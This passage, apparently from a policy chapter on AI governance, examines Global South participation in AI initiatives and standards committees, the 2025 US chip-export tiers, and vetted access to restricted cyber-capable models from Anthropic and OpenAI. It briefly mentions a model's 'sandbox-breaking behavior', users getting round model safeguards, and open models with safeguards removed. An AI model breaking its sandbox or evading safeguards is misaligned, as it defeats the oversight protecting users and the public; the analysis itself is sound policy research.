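The seven countries that took part in all seven items are the members of the G7. That count is not very informative, because one item was a statement by the G7's ministers, which no other country could join. Without that statement, nine countries would have taken part in every item, since the two that took part in six can have missed only the statement. Several other items were restricted too. The G20 has 19 member countries, the Global Partnership admits new members only by unanimity, and the British government chose whom to invite to Bletchley.

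The figure of 118 is sturdier, because removing the closed clubs from the sample cannot reduce the number of countries that take part in no initiative. Adding initiatives can, and the advisory body left out both UN and regional texts. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 on behalf of nearly every state in the world. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists a continental AI strategy and several white papers from African Union bodies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali in April 2025. If that declaration counted, the number of African countries taking part in no initiative would fall from 48 to at most six, and the world total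 would fall from 118 to 76 or fewer. The advisory body still had a reasonable case for leaving out regional texts. An African declaration puts little pressure on a laboratory in California, and the body wanted to know who takes part in initiatives that reach across regions.

The count also stops in mid-2024. At that point, 75 countries were in at least one of the seven initiatives and 118 were in none. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has 90 endorsing states, so at least 15 of them must come from those 118. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 was the first international meeting on AI to bring together every UN member state. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. The gap in participation between Global North and Global South states has therefore narrowed a great deal in two years,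 though mostly in forums that cannot make binding rules.

People who repeat the UN's figures tend to leave out the qualifications. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes the seven countries as parties to "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives", but the UN's advisory body had described its sample as seven "prominent" initiatives outside the UN.

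The 2025 Global Index for AI Safety also measured presence, but in a smaller group of countries. Of the 40 it surveyed, 6 had signed all five of the declarations it considered. A survey of 40 countries necessarily leaves out most of the 118.

### Drafting a text and signing it

Chinasa Okolo, who runs a research organisation in Washington, and Mubarak Raji, a Nigerian lawyer, give a fuller picture of how Southern states take part, but without numbers. Their chapter, a narrative review, covers national policies region by region, then the main international agreements, and describes who was involved in each, mostly up to July 2025. They had no fixed rule for choosing cases, so the chapter can show how exclusion happens but not how common it is.

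The Council of Europe's convention shows why signatures are a poor guide to who took part in making the rules. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate it, but none had signed by July 2025. Counting only signatories would therefore miss their influence on the wording, though counting every negotiator would suggest a commitment they had not made. By contrast, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the OECD Principles but had no vote on the text because they are not OECD members.

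Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion should mean a significant role in originating an agreement, rather than a place on the sidelines or an invitation to sign a finished text. In terms of the ladder, they want voice at the stage when it matters most.

They also describe how limited internet access and a lack of data centres keep many countries from producing their own evidence. About 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide, and nearly half the world's data centres are in the United States. Some of their figures for the South depend heavily on whether it includes China. They report that China holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent, so the South leads the world in AI patents with China and has very few without it.

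About 13 African countries had an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025, and Nigeria and Kenya had AI bills before their parliaments. Chile, Brazil, Mexico and Peru also had AI bills, some of which sort AI systems by risk. No Pacific island state had an AI-specific framework, although Fiji planned one by 2027. These countries are therefore making rules at home, and the weakness Okolo and Raji identify lies mainly in the international bodies and the resources behind them.

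### Clubs that say they want more members

Some of the smaller bodies have tried to widen their membership. According to the ITU, the Global Partnership on AI, meeting in New Delhi in 2024, called for a more diverse membership "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". But existing members must still agree unanimously to admit a new one, so the declaration did not give any country a right to join.

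The network of AI safety institutes is harder to join and offers its members more. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They run joint tests and write guidance together, so membership gives a state a say and some help producing evidence. Kenya is the only clear Global South member of the ten, though Singapore could be counted as a second.

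Technical capacity explains most of the network's membership, but not all of it. Australia and Kenya are members, though neither had a safety institute of its own when the network began in 2024. India announced one in early 2025 and is still not a member. It may not have wanted to join, so its absence does not prove that anyone ranked it below the others.

### How a technical standard is made

Okolo and Raji's discussion of "standards bodies" covers the OECD, UNESCO and a 2018 civil society declaration, but leaves out SC 42, the committee that writes most of the international technical standards for AI. SC 42 (formally ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) began work in 2018 and is a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology.

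A standard usually takes around three years and passes through five stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national standards body, such as Kenya's or Germany's, typically proposes the project. Two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
2. **Drafting.** Experts whom the national bodies nominate write the text in a working group. They speak for themselves and not for their governments, and the convenor of the group looks for consensus instead of counting votes.
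3. **Committee draft.** The national bodies send in comments, and the drafters have to respond to them.
4. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote on the draft over 12 weeks. It passes if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Publication.** The text appears as an international standard, sometimes after one more ballot.

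A country's right to vote in ISO depends on its class of membership. Full members can vote, correspondent members attend as observers, and subscriber members cannot take part in the work. A full member can join SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, either as a participating member with one vote or as an observing member without one. Many decisions under ISO/IEC rules require only a simple majority of the participating members that vote.

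Rwanda's vote counts as much as Japan's in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which formally makes this one of the more equal arrangements in AI governance. But the committee seldom splits on a vote. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions, all of them unanimous unless the record notes otherwise. Experts have usually settled the arguments in the working groups before a vote, so a national body that votes but sends nobody to draft misses those discussions. The rule that five members must supply experts also makes it hard for a poorer country to start a project, because it needs four others that share its concern and can spare the staff.

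### Who is on the committee

In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members of the AI standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. By September 2025 there were 49 participating and 26 observing members, according to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which puts the share of national bodies from developing countries at more than a third. The committee's membership is thus wider than that of the network of safety institutes, and many of the new members can vote.

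Europe is heavily represented. On an older list of about 40 participating members, roughly half were European. Africa had five (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe) and Latin America had one, Ecuador. The parent committee shows a similar pattern. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) recorded 28 participating members at its meeting in Darwin, Australia, 14 of them European, two African and one Latin American.

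Membership figures also don't show who writes the standards. SC 42 has more than 800 experts, and a third of the members may not supply a third of the experts. A large delegation can place people in every working group, while a lone delegate has to choose which ones to join. On an older list, the convenors of the five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. The chair is American, and the American standards institute runs the secretariat.

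Some organisations that are not countries also have access to the committee's work, though without a vote, and ISO publishes a list of them. The list includes the European Commission, the European Parliament, the European trade unions' confederation and the European medical technology industry, but no regional organisation from Africa, Asia or Latin America.

### What it costs to attend

The rules recognise membership dues, direct spending by national bodies, travel, and the value of the experts' time as costs. Time is probably the largest. SC 42 had 61 active projects in September 2025, and a participating member is supposed to vote on every formal ballot. In rich countries, technology companies often pay their own staff to do this work, but a small standards office whose engineers also handle cement and food labels has no such help.

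Travel adds to the burden of taking part. SC 42 has held its in-person plenaries in Beijing, Sunnyvale, Dublin, Tokyo, Berlin, Vienna, Seoul, Versailles and Delhi, and in October 2025 it met in Australia, where Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts. None of these places is in Africa or Latin America. About half of the 250 or so people at a typical plenary now join online. They save the fare, but they still give up a working week and miss the informal conversations between sessions.

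Judging by the parent committee's attendance lists, the location of a meeting may affect which countries attend. Tanzania observed the Chengdu meeting in November 2025 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025), and Peru observed the São Paulo meeting in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Neither had been at the Darwin meeting. Zimbabwe was at Darwin and Chengdu but is not on the São Paulo list. These few appearances prove little, but Peru's is what one would expect if countries are more likely to attend when the journey is shorter.

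Okolo and Raji recommend travel funds, clear metrics for inclusion, and working groups on how standards should work where internet access is poor. One good metric could come from ISO's procedure, in which drafters respond to each national body's comments. Someone with access to the files could count how many of each body's comments changed the text. That would measure each country's influence far better than a membership list does.

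### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 117 AI standards adopted by ISO/IEC, the ITU and the engineers' association IEEE as of June 2024, up from 3 in 2018. It also found that standards bodies have no agreed definitions of common terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". Whoever writes a standard has to choose what these terms mean, and that choice can later acquire legal or commercial force.

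Trade law is one way that international standards come to affect countries that did not help draft them. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product should generally base its rules on the relevant international standard if one exists. If it does so, other members must presume that the rules are not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If it departs from the standard, it may have to justify itself. The agreement covers goods, so it applies more clearly to a medical scanner with AI inside than to a chatbot sold as an online service. It also says that developing countries should not be expected to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. This gives some protection to a poor country that had no part in drafting a standard, provided it has lawyers who can invoke the provision.

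Buyers can make a standard binding without any law. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation does so. In 2025 SC 42 published a companion standard for the auditors. If a bank or ministry requires certification in its tenders, a software company in Nairobi that wants the contract has to pay for an audit, even if Kenyan law does not require one.

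European law has the most direct effect. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company can prove compliance in another way, but this is harder and riskier. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write these standards, and only European national bodies vote in them. They can adopt texts from ISO, and they coordinate with it. For one series of documents on AI and functional safety, the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 plan includes a joint ballot with the European committee. An African or Asian country can therefore influence a rule that its exporters will have to meet in Europe, but only at the ISO stage, and only if the Europeans adopt the ISO text.

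### Rules made outside the Western bodies

All the counts so far start from institutions that Western states founded or lead. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, a University of Cambridge study, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that this focus hides most of the activity. They collected 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), 72 from Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and 71 from the G20. A language model first coded the documents by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, and mapped the connections between them.

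Ten themes were priorities in all four forums, including education and skills, gender equality, work and climate policy. The researchers mainly argue that the forums reach similar ends by different means, a pattern the researchers call functional equivalence. To reduce bias in AI systems, for example, APEC favours regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. ASEAN asks those who deploy a system to build in safeguards, the African Union wants to close the underlying social gaps, and the G20 asks for training data from many languages and cultures. The forums differ more sharply on data. APEC and the G20 want data to flow across borders, while the African Union stresses each state's control over data generated on its territory.

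The study is a fair corrective to the UN's count. ASEAN works by consensus, so Laos can hold up a text as easily as Indonesia can, which is a stronger form of participation than signing the Bletchley Declaration. Chairing a forum also gives a country influence over the forum's agenda, and Southern countries, counting China and Saudi Arabia, held the G20 presidency for six of the nine years from 2016 to 2024.

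The study's GDP figure does not support its argument. The summary describes a "global majority, representing 62% of the world's GDP" that rejects the choice between American and Chinese models. But the 62 per cent is APEC's share, and APEC's 21 members include the United States, China and Japan. Much of that GDP therefore belongs to the two powers whose rivalry the others are supposed to be avoiding.

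Turobov and colleagues also offer too little evidence for their claim of functional equivalence. They studied the forums' documents, not the effects of those documents, so they cannot show that four approaches to bias reduce it equally, or at all. They write that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards, but the line they quote comes from a voluntary guide and says only that deployers "should" have them. Some of the content is also borrowed. The G20 took its AI principles from the OECD's, and Okolo and Raji find that the seven principles in ASEAN's guide resemble the OECD's.

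On AI safety, these forums fill only part of the gap. AI risks are among the fifteen most frequent themes for the African Union and the G20, but not for APEC or ASEAN. Rules on data, skills and fairness affect how people in a region use AI, while most decisions about building and testing frontier models happen elsewhere.

Participants can share the work unevenly even when the leadership comes from outside the West. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a UN-centred system that includes all countries. Its contributors include Sri Lanka's computer emergency team, the Arab ICT Organization and an expert from a federal university in southern Brazil, but all the institutions in its writing group are based in Beijing.

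## Which states are trusted with capable AI

A government can vote on every committee that writes AI rules and still be unable to buy the chips or use the models those rules cover. A trusted state is one whose government, firms or citizens can get capable AI, or the chips to build it, on easier terms than those in other states. Governments rarely announce whom they trust, so the best evidence is who gets chip licences and model accounts. The two cases with the fullest public record are both American. The first is a government rule on chip exports from January 2025. The second is a series of decisions in 2026, some by a company and some by the US government, about who could use a model unusually good at finding software flaws.

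### The chip-export tiers of January 2025

Most of the specialised chips behind frontier models are graphics processing units (GPUs). In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) put the American company Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at up to 95 per cent. On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, published a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. BIS (2025) also claimed authority over chips made abroad with certain American technology or equipment, so few buyers anywhere could avoid the rule.

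The rule sorted countries into three tiers.

- **Top tier.** BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. They could buy as many chips as they liked.
- **Middle tier.** About 120 countries faced a cap, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The official summary, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets it at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country. A government could double that by signing an arrangement to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.
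- **Barred tier.** China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were among the states that could not buy the chips.

Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were within this limit, many of them from universities and hospitals.

If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a plausible figure for a good chip of that period in a large cluster, then 50,000 chips need about 58 days for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold in Belfield's scheme (10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 5 million seconds). With 1,700 chips, the same run takes more than four and a half years. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a model on the scale of the frontier models of early 2025, but only by using nearly all its chips for two months.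 Most poor countries would never have come near the cap, so it mattered more to countries such as India, which had the money and the engineers to attempt a frontier model.

The rule's treatment of companies is better evidence of a ranking than the caps. A company that met high security standards could become a "verified end user" and stop counting against its country's limit. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions checks on ownership, staff, suppliers and data security. A company with its headquarters in the top tier could apply for "universal" status, a lasting permission to place up to 7 per cent of its total AI computing capacity, probably hundreds of thousands of chips, in countries around the world. A middle-tier company that met what the White House called "the same security requirements" could apply only for "national" status, worth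 up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

That quantity is more than six times the cap for the company's whole country. But two companies with equally good security still had different rights depending on where they were headquartered, which is an inequality of standing rather than capability. The rule applied the same test to subsidiaries, so an Indian company's branch in Germany could not use the German exemption.

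One possible defence of judging by country is that a government can order a company to hand over equipment, or fail to stop smugglers, and an audit of the company alone would miss that danger. The White House gave two reasons for choosing the 18 countries: "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems aligned with American security and foreign policy interests. Any state could in principle meet the first test by enforcing its export laws well, but the second depends on political alignment. The White House did not say how much each counted. A middle-tier government that signed the proposed arrangement got a higher cap but stayed in the middle tier.

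The rule made it harder to get around its limits by renting computing power abroad. Top-tier buyers using the exemption had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent the chips to companies from outside the tier to train the most compute-intensive closed models. BIS also restricted exports of those models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It did not restrict the weights of open models, which anyone can download, so middle-tier developers could still build on those.

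### What replaced the tiers

The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025. BIS told its officers not to enforce it, said it would publish a formal withdrawal, and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule had annoyed states in more than one tier, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote of a "backlash from allies and partners" (CNAS (2025)).

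Until a replacement takes effect, exporters remain under the licensing controls of October 2022 and October 2023, on which the 2025 rule was built. Those controls mainly target China and set no country quotas. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting American hardware, models and standards "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", as MeriTalk reported. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* describes the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched in October 2025 to carry out this proposal. The programme promotes exports but does not decide who needs a licence.

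Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in the capped tier in January 2025, but within months the new administration had announced major AI deals with Gulf governments. A state's terms now depend more on what it can offer in a negotiation. This is better for rich states outside the old top tier than a fixed cap was. States with little to invest gain less, because the cap hardly affected them and they have lost a published rule they could object to.

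### Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model could find security flaws in software that people had missed for decades, which made it useful to attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, most of them American, through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first. The organisations included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI*.

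Before June, the UK AI Security Institute was the only organisation outside the United States known to have access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, from the Croatian outlet Bug.hr. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere asked for access, or at least a briefing on the flaws. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco to negotiate.

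In early June Anthropic extended access to its Mythos model to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It didn't name the countries, but the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, listed 14, which Business Standard repeated: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The group reportedly also included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code "could be catastrophic", and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to the company's statement in Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*.

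A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Claude Fable 5, which had strict safeguards and was open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners. On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The government was worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The National Law Review calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

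Some early partners kept access to the older Preview version. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names the American companies Dragos and Cisco among them and reports that ENISA was cut off. Press reports had named the agency as a new partner less than three weeks earlier.

Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. An unnamed source in Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) put the number at more than 100. About three weeks after the order, the government lifted most of the restrictions. By then Anthropic had added safeguards and offered the government more early access to future models. Fable 5 returned for all users, but Anthropic was still trying to extend Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners and, according to ITPro's *Why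 the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, only "hoped" that they would include foreign ones.

### Who can use Mythos now

Since 6 October 2026 organisations have applied through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes its three levels:

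1. **Defense Access** covers investigating incidents and analysing flaws and malicious software. Businesses, universities, governments, volunteer maintainers of shared software and some individual researchers can apply.
2. **Red Team Access** adds simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Individuals cannot get it.
3. **Specialized Access** is for a few organisations authorised to test power grids, flight systems, payment networks and the like. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

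The access level makes a large practical difference. Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking exercises, five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access the model completed 4, and with Red Team Access it completed 34.

The published conditions concern an applicant's work and security, and none mentions nationality. For a bank in Lagos or a telecoms company in Lahore, that is an improvement on the order of 12 June. But the US government still has a part in admissions to the highest level, and Glasswing members move into that level without a new review for models they already use. Members who joined when the scheme was mostly American therefore keep an advantage.

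The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Business customers can also use it through a code-scanning product without joining the programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Britain's access was the earliest of any foreign state's, but it has not been continuous. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release, but ITPro had reported that Anthropic left the institute out of testing for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, for the first time.

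### How OpenAI chooses its users

OpenAI has a similar system for the restricted cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations. In April, OpenAI expanded it to thousands of people and hundreds of teams and promised "democratized access", meaning that it would admit applicants of any size based on objective criteria and identity checks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes the scheme.

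The strongest version is now GPT-6 Cyber, a form of Astra trained to find and exploit flaws, which OpenAI released in November to selected customers in its Daybreak Red tier. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI monitors their activity, checks that it is authorised, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, all American, were among the early users. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services that are short of money. Southern governments would benefit most if foreign agencies are eligible.

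In an April interview with Gold (2026), *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the company did not think it should be the sole judge of who gets its tools and would take some guidance from the White House. She was announcing access for American government bodies, including state and local offices. In June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, at the US government's request and gave the authorities details of the partners who could use it. A company that shares these decisions with its own government gives up some power over access, but that does not give users in places such as Nairobi any more say.

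### Does the line follow North and South?

The 14 countries named in June can be compared with the chip rule's top tier from 17 months earlier.

| | Named in June 2026 | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| **Top tier in 2025** (without the US and UK, which already had access) | Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden | Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Norway, Taiwan |
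| **Middle tier in 2025** | India, Switzerland | about 118 others |

The press named 12 of the 17 top-tier countries (71 per cent) and fewer than 2 per cent of the middle tier. Anthropic's choice of partners therefore closely matches the withdrawn government rule, but this does not show that the company used the rule's list. Anthropic consulted the US government about the expansion, but both may have favoured rich countries with big technology sectors. The press list may also be incomplete. Anthropic said "more than 15" countries, and the United States was probably one of them, since the new group included American companies. That leaves at least one country unnamed, which could be Britain or Denmark.

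Wealth and colonial history explain the exclusions better than the admissions. A country almost had to be Northern to be among the 14 or in the chip rule's top tier, but being Northern was far from enough. India is the only clearly Southern country of the 14, and the top tier had none. Many Northern countries were also left out. Poland, Portugal, Austria and Greece were all in the capped tier, as was Switzerland, one of the richest countries in the world.

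Alliance with the United States does not fully explain which states are trusted either. Most of the 14 are American treaty allies, but in 2025 the top tier excluded 19 of NATO's 32 members and included Ireland, which is neutral.

Market size would explain why India was admitted and why Norway and Finland are absent. It does not explain the inclusion of New Zealand, whose economy is smaller than Norway's or Finland's, or the absence of Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia, whose economies are all larger than Belgium's or Sweden's. A better explanation for New Zealand is its membership in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

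Anthropic and the White House both gave security practice as the reason, which is the hardest to check because neither published scores for the countries or organisations it assessed. Security practice probably explains some of the pattern, but Anthropic's other criterion, the number of people who depend on an organisation's code, may explain more. Belgium hosts Swift and Euroclear, two financial networks that much of the world uses, and Samsung's phones and chips are used worldwide. Under that criterion, a country is included because of the companies it hosts, so the inequality is one of capability. Few African or Latin American companies write software that 100 million people in other countries depend on.

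The US government made none of these distinctions among foreign states in its emergency order of 12 June, even for top-tier allies. Japanese and Ghanaian engineers both lost access, as did foreign staff in Anthropic's own offices. When the government relaxed the order, American organisations regained access first. Foreign users had to wait until it lifted most of the restrictions, about three weeks after the order. Southern complaints about a North–South divide are right about who gets access in ordinary times, but they understate how much other rich states' access also depends on the US government.

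### The case for restriction

The 2025 rule and the Mythos scheme rest on similar fears, including misuse. The White House wrote that powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or carry out mass surveillance. Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners used Mythos to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. A criminal group with the same tool could have found and exploited flaws like these.

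The risks of theft and diversion depend on conditions in the recipient country, so a supplier would be careless to consider only who first buys chips and models and ignore where they go. Thieves can copy a model from a badly guarded data centre, and a dealer in a country with weak export controls can resell chips to a barred state.

The restriction can also be defended as temporary. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If so, the restriction was meant to give the owners of important software a head start on repairs, not to keep the capability from the rest of the world permanently. People without access benefit from those repairs too. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in the Firefox browser, for example, the fix protects users in Dhaka as well as in Denver. In October Anthropic began offering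 free scans to open-source projects, whose code anyone may use, as part of its Cyber Mission (Anthropic, 2026).

This is a good argument for protecting shared software first, but it covers less of what a Southern government needs. A tax authority in Pakistan or a bank in Nigeria also runs code written by its own staff or a local contractor, which no Glasswing partner was going to scan. Anthropic says its generally available models can still look for flaws in source code the user owns, which helps, though those models have stricter safeguards and find fewer flaws. A patch also protects only those who install it. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what flaw it corrects, so offices that update slowly may be worse off for a while.

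Restrictions can also fail to achieve their purpose if the people they exclude find another supplier. A security executive quoted by ITPro said that the Chinese company 360 Security Technology had launched a platform resembling Mythos during the American ban. Another executive said that security chiefs around the world had become wary of relying on models that could become unavailable overnight. Some security researchers complain that the limits on the defenders' tier of OpenAI's programme leave them behind attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. The seriousness of this problem depends on how far open models lag behind restricted ones. If the lag is only six to twelve months, the benefit of the restrictions would soon be lost.

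### The gatekeeping objection

Gatekeeping means control by a few states or firms over who may develop or use capable AI. Objections to it became prominent at the United Nations in September 2026, when governments were discussing proposals to "pace" frontier AI, or slow its development so that safety measures can keep up. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took these proposals seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a slowdown could lead to such control. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects his statement with those of other governments.

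Nigeria went further when its vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's speech to the General Assembly, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to what it could do for health, schools, farming and the economy.

Dar accepted that frontier AI may need slowing and objected to one way of doing it, while Shettima questioned how much weight the danger deserves. Shettima's position is harder to maintain after a year in which AI models found tens of thousands of flaws in software that Nigerian banks and ministries also use. But a serious argument that LaForge had made in 2024 supports it. Rich countries with advanced AI industries worry mainly about misuse, LaForge wrote, while developing countries worry more about "missed use", the harm of going without a technology that could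 improve farming, health care and education. Registers of AI incidents do not record this kind of harm, such as when a clinic never gets a diagnostic tool.

LaForge also argued that proposals to contain AI, including pauses and an agency modelled on the nuclear one, would entrench rich incumbents and hold back new developers in poorer countries. By his count, 101 of 109 important machine-learning models came from the United States, Western Europe or China, and two came from the Global South, in which he evidently did not include China. Both were Egyptian. He wanted the risks that matter to developing countries to be given the same weight as misuse, and those countries to have more say in setting the agenda.

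### Do thresholds and pacing freeze the ranks?

A rule with a compute threshold applies only to models trained with more than a given number of operations. One version of the gatekeeping objection is that such rules keep the current leaders ahead, because they trained models above the threshold before it existed, while everyone else will face the rule as they catch up. Whether that happens depends on what the rule requires of those who exceed the threshold.

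Suppose a leading company trains with 10<sup>27</sup> operations and a newcomer with 10<sup>25</sup>. A universal ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> stops the leader from scaling further and lets the newcomer catch up, if it can get the chips. A rule that lets every developer double its compute once a year keeps the newcomer at a hundredth of the leader's compute indefinitely. A licence open only to companies with a record of safe frontier training shuts the newcomer out. All three would slow the frontier, and supporters could call any of them pacing, but Dar's warning fits the last two much better than the first.

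Defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds spare small developers. On the assumptions used above for the chip caps, a start-up in Nairobi with 100 advanced chips would need about 79 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a reporting duty that begins at that level would not burden it. LaForge's worry about heavy licensing and reporting applies more strongly to rules that also cover small models, or to rules that Southern governments copy from Brussels without the threshold.

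The reply is weaker for a state that wants to build its own frontier model. India's foreign minister told the same General Assembly that each nation had a right to develop its own models. An Indian company might reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a few years, and a threshold combined with chip caps could then stop it. The 2025 rule had both, and the White House said one aim was "keeping frontier training at home". That was gatekeeping, whatever its merits as security policy. A compute ceiling without limits on chip sales would be much less open to the charge but harder to enforce, because regulators would lose their easiest way of knowing who could break it.

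Finland and Norway proposed another approach two days before Dar spoke. Their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models asked for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and asked governments to explore setting up an international institution. The Norwegian government said that 22 leaders supported it at the launch. If such an institution set the tests, a model's maker or the US government would no longer decide alone whether it was safe enough, and models from Bangalore and San Francisco would face the same tests. That would address only part of Pakistan's concern, which is also about who may use a model once it exists. Testing before release does not settle that question. A British institute tested Mythos 5.2, for example, but a foreign organisation that wants Specialized Access to test high-risk systems such as power grids still needs a review in which the US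 government takes part.

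## The "responsible" state in rules on military AI

Governments that limit who may use capable civilian models also buy AI for their own armed forces, which use it to sort surveillance images, suggest targets, steer drones and manage supplies. Most international rules on these uses are voluntary, and their usual word for acceptable conduct is "responsible". A state that calls its own military AI responsible implies that some other states' military AI is not. As with the old standard of civilisation, the states that set the criteria may be the ones that meet them.

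### Three sets of rules

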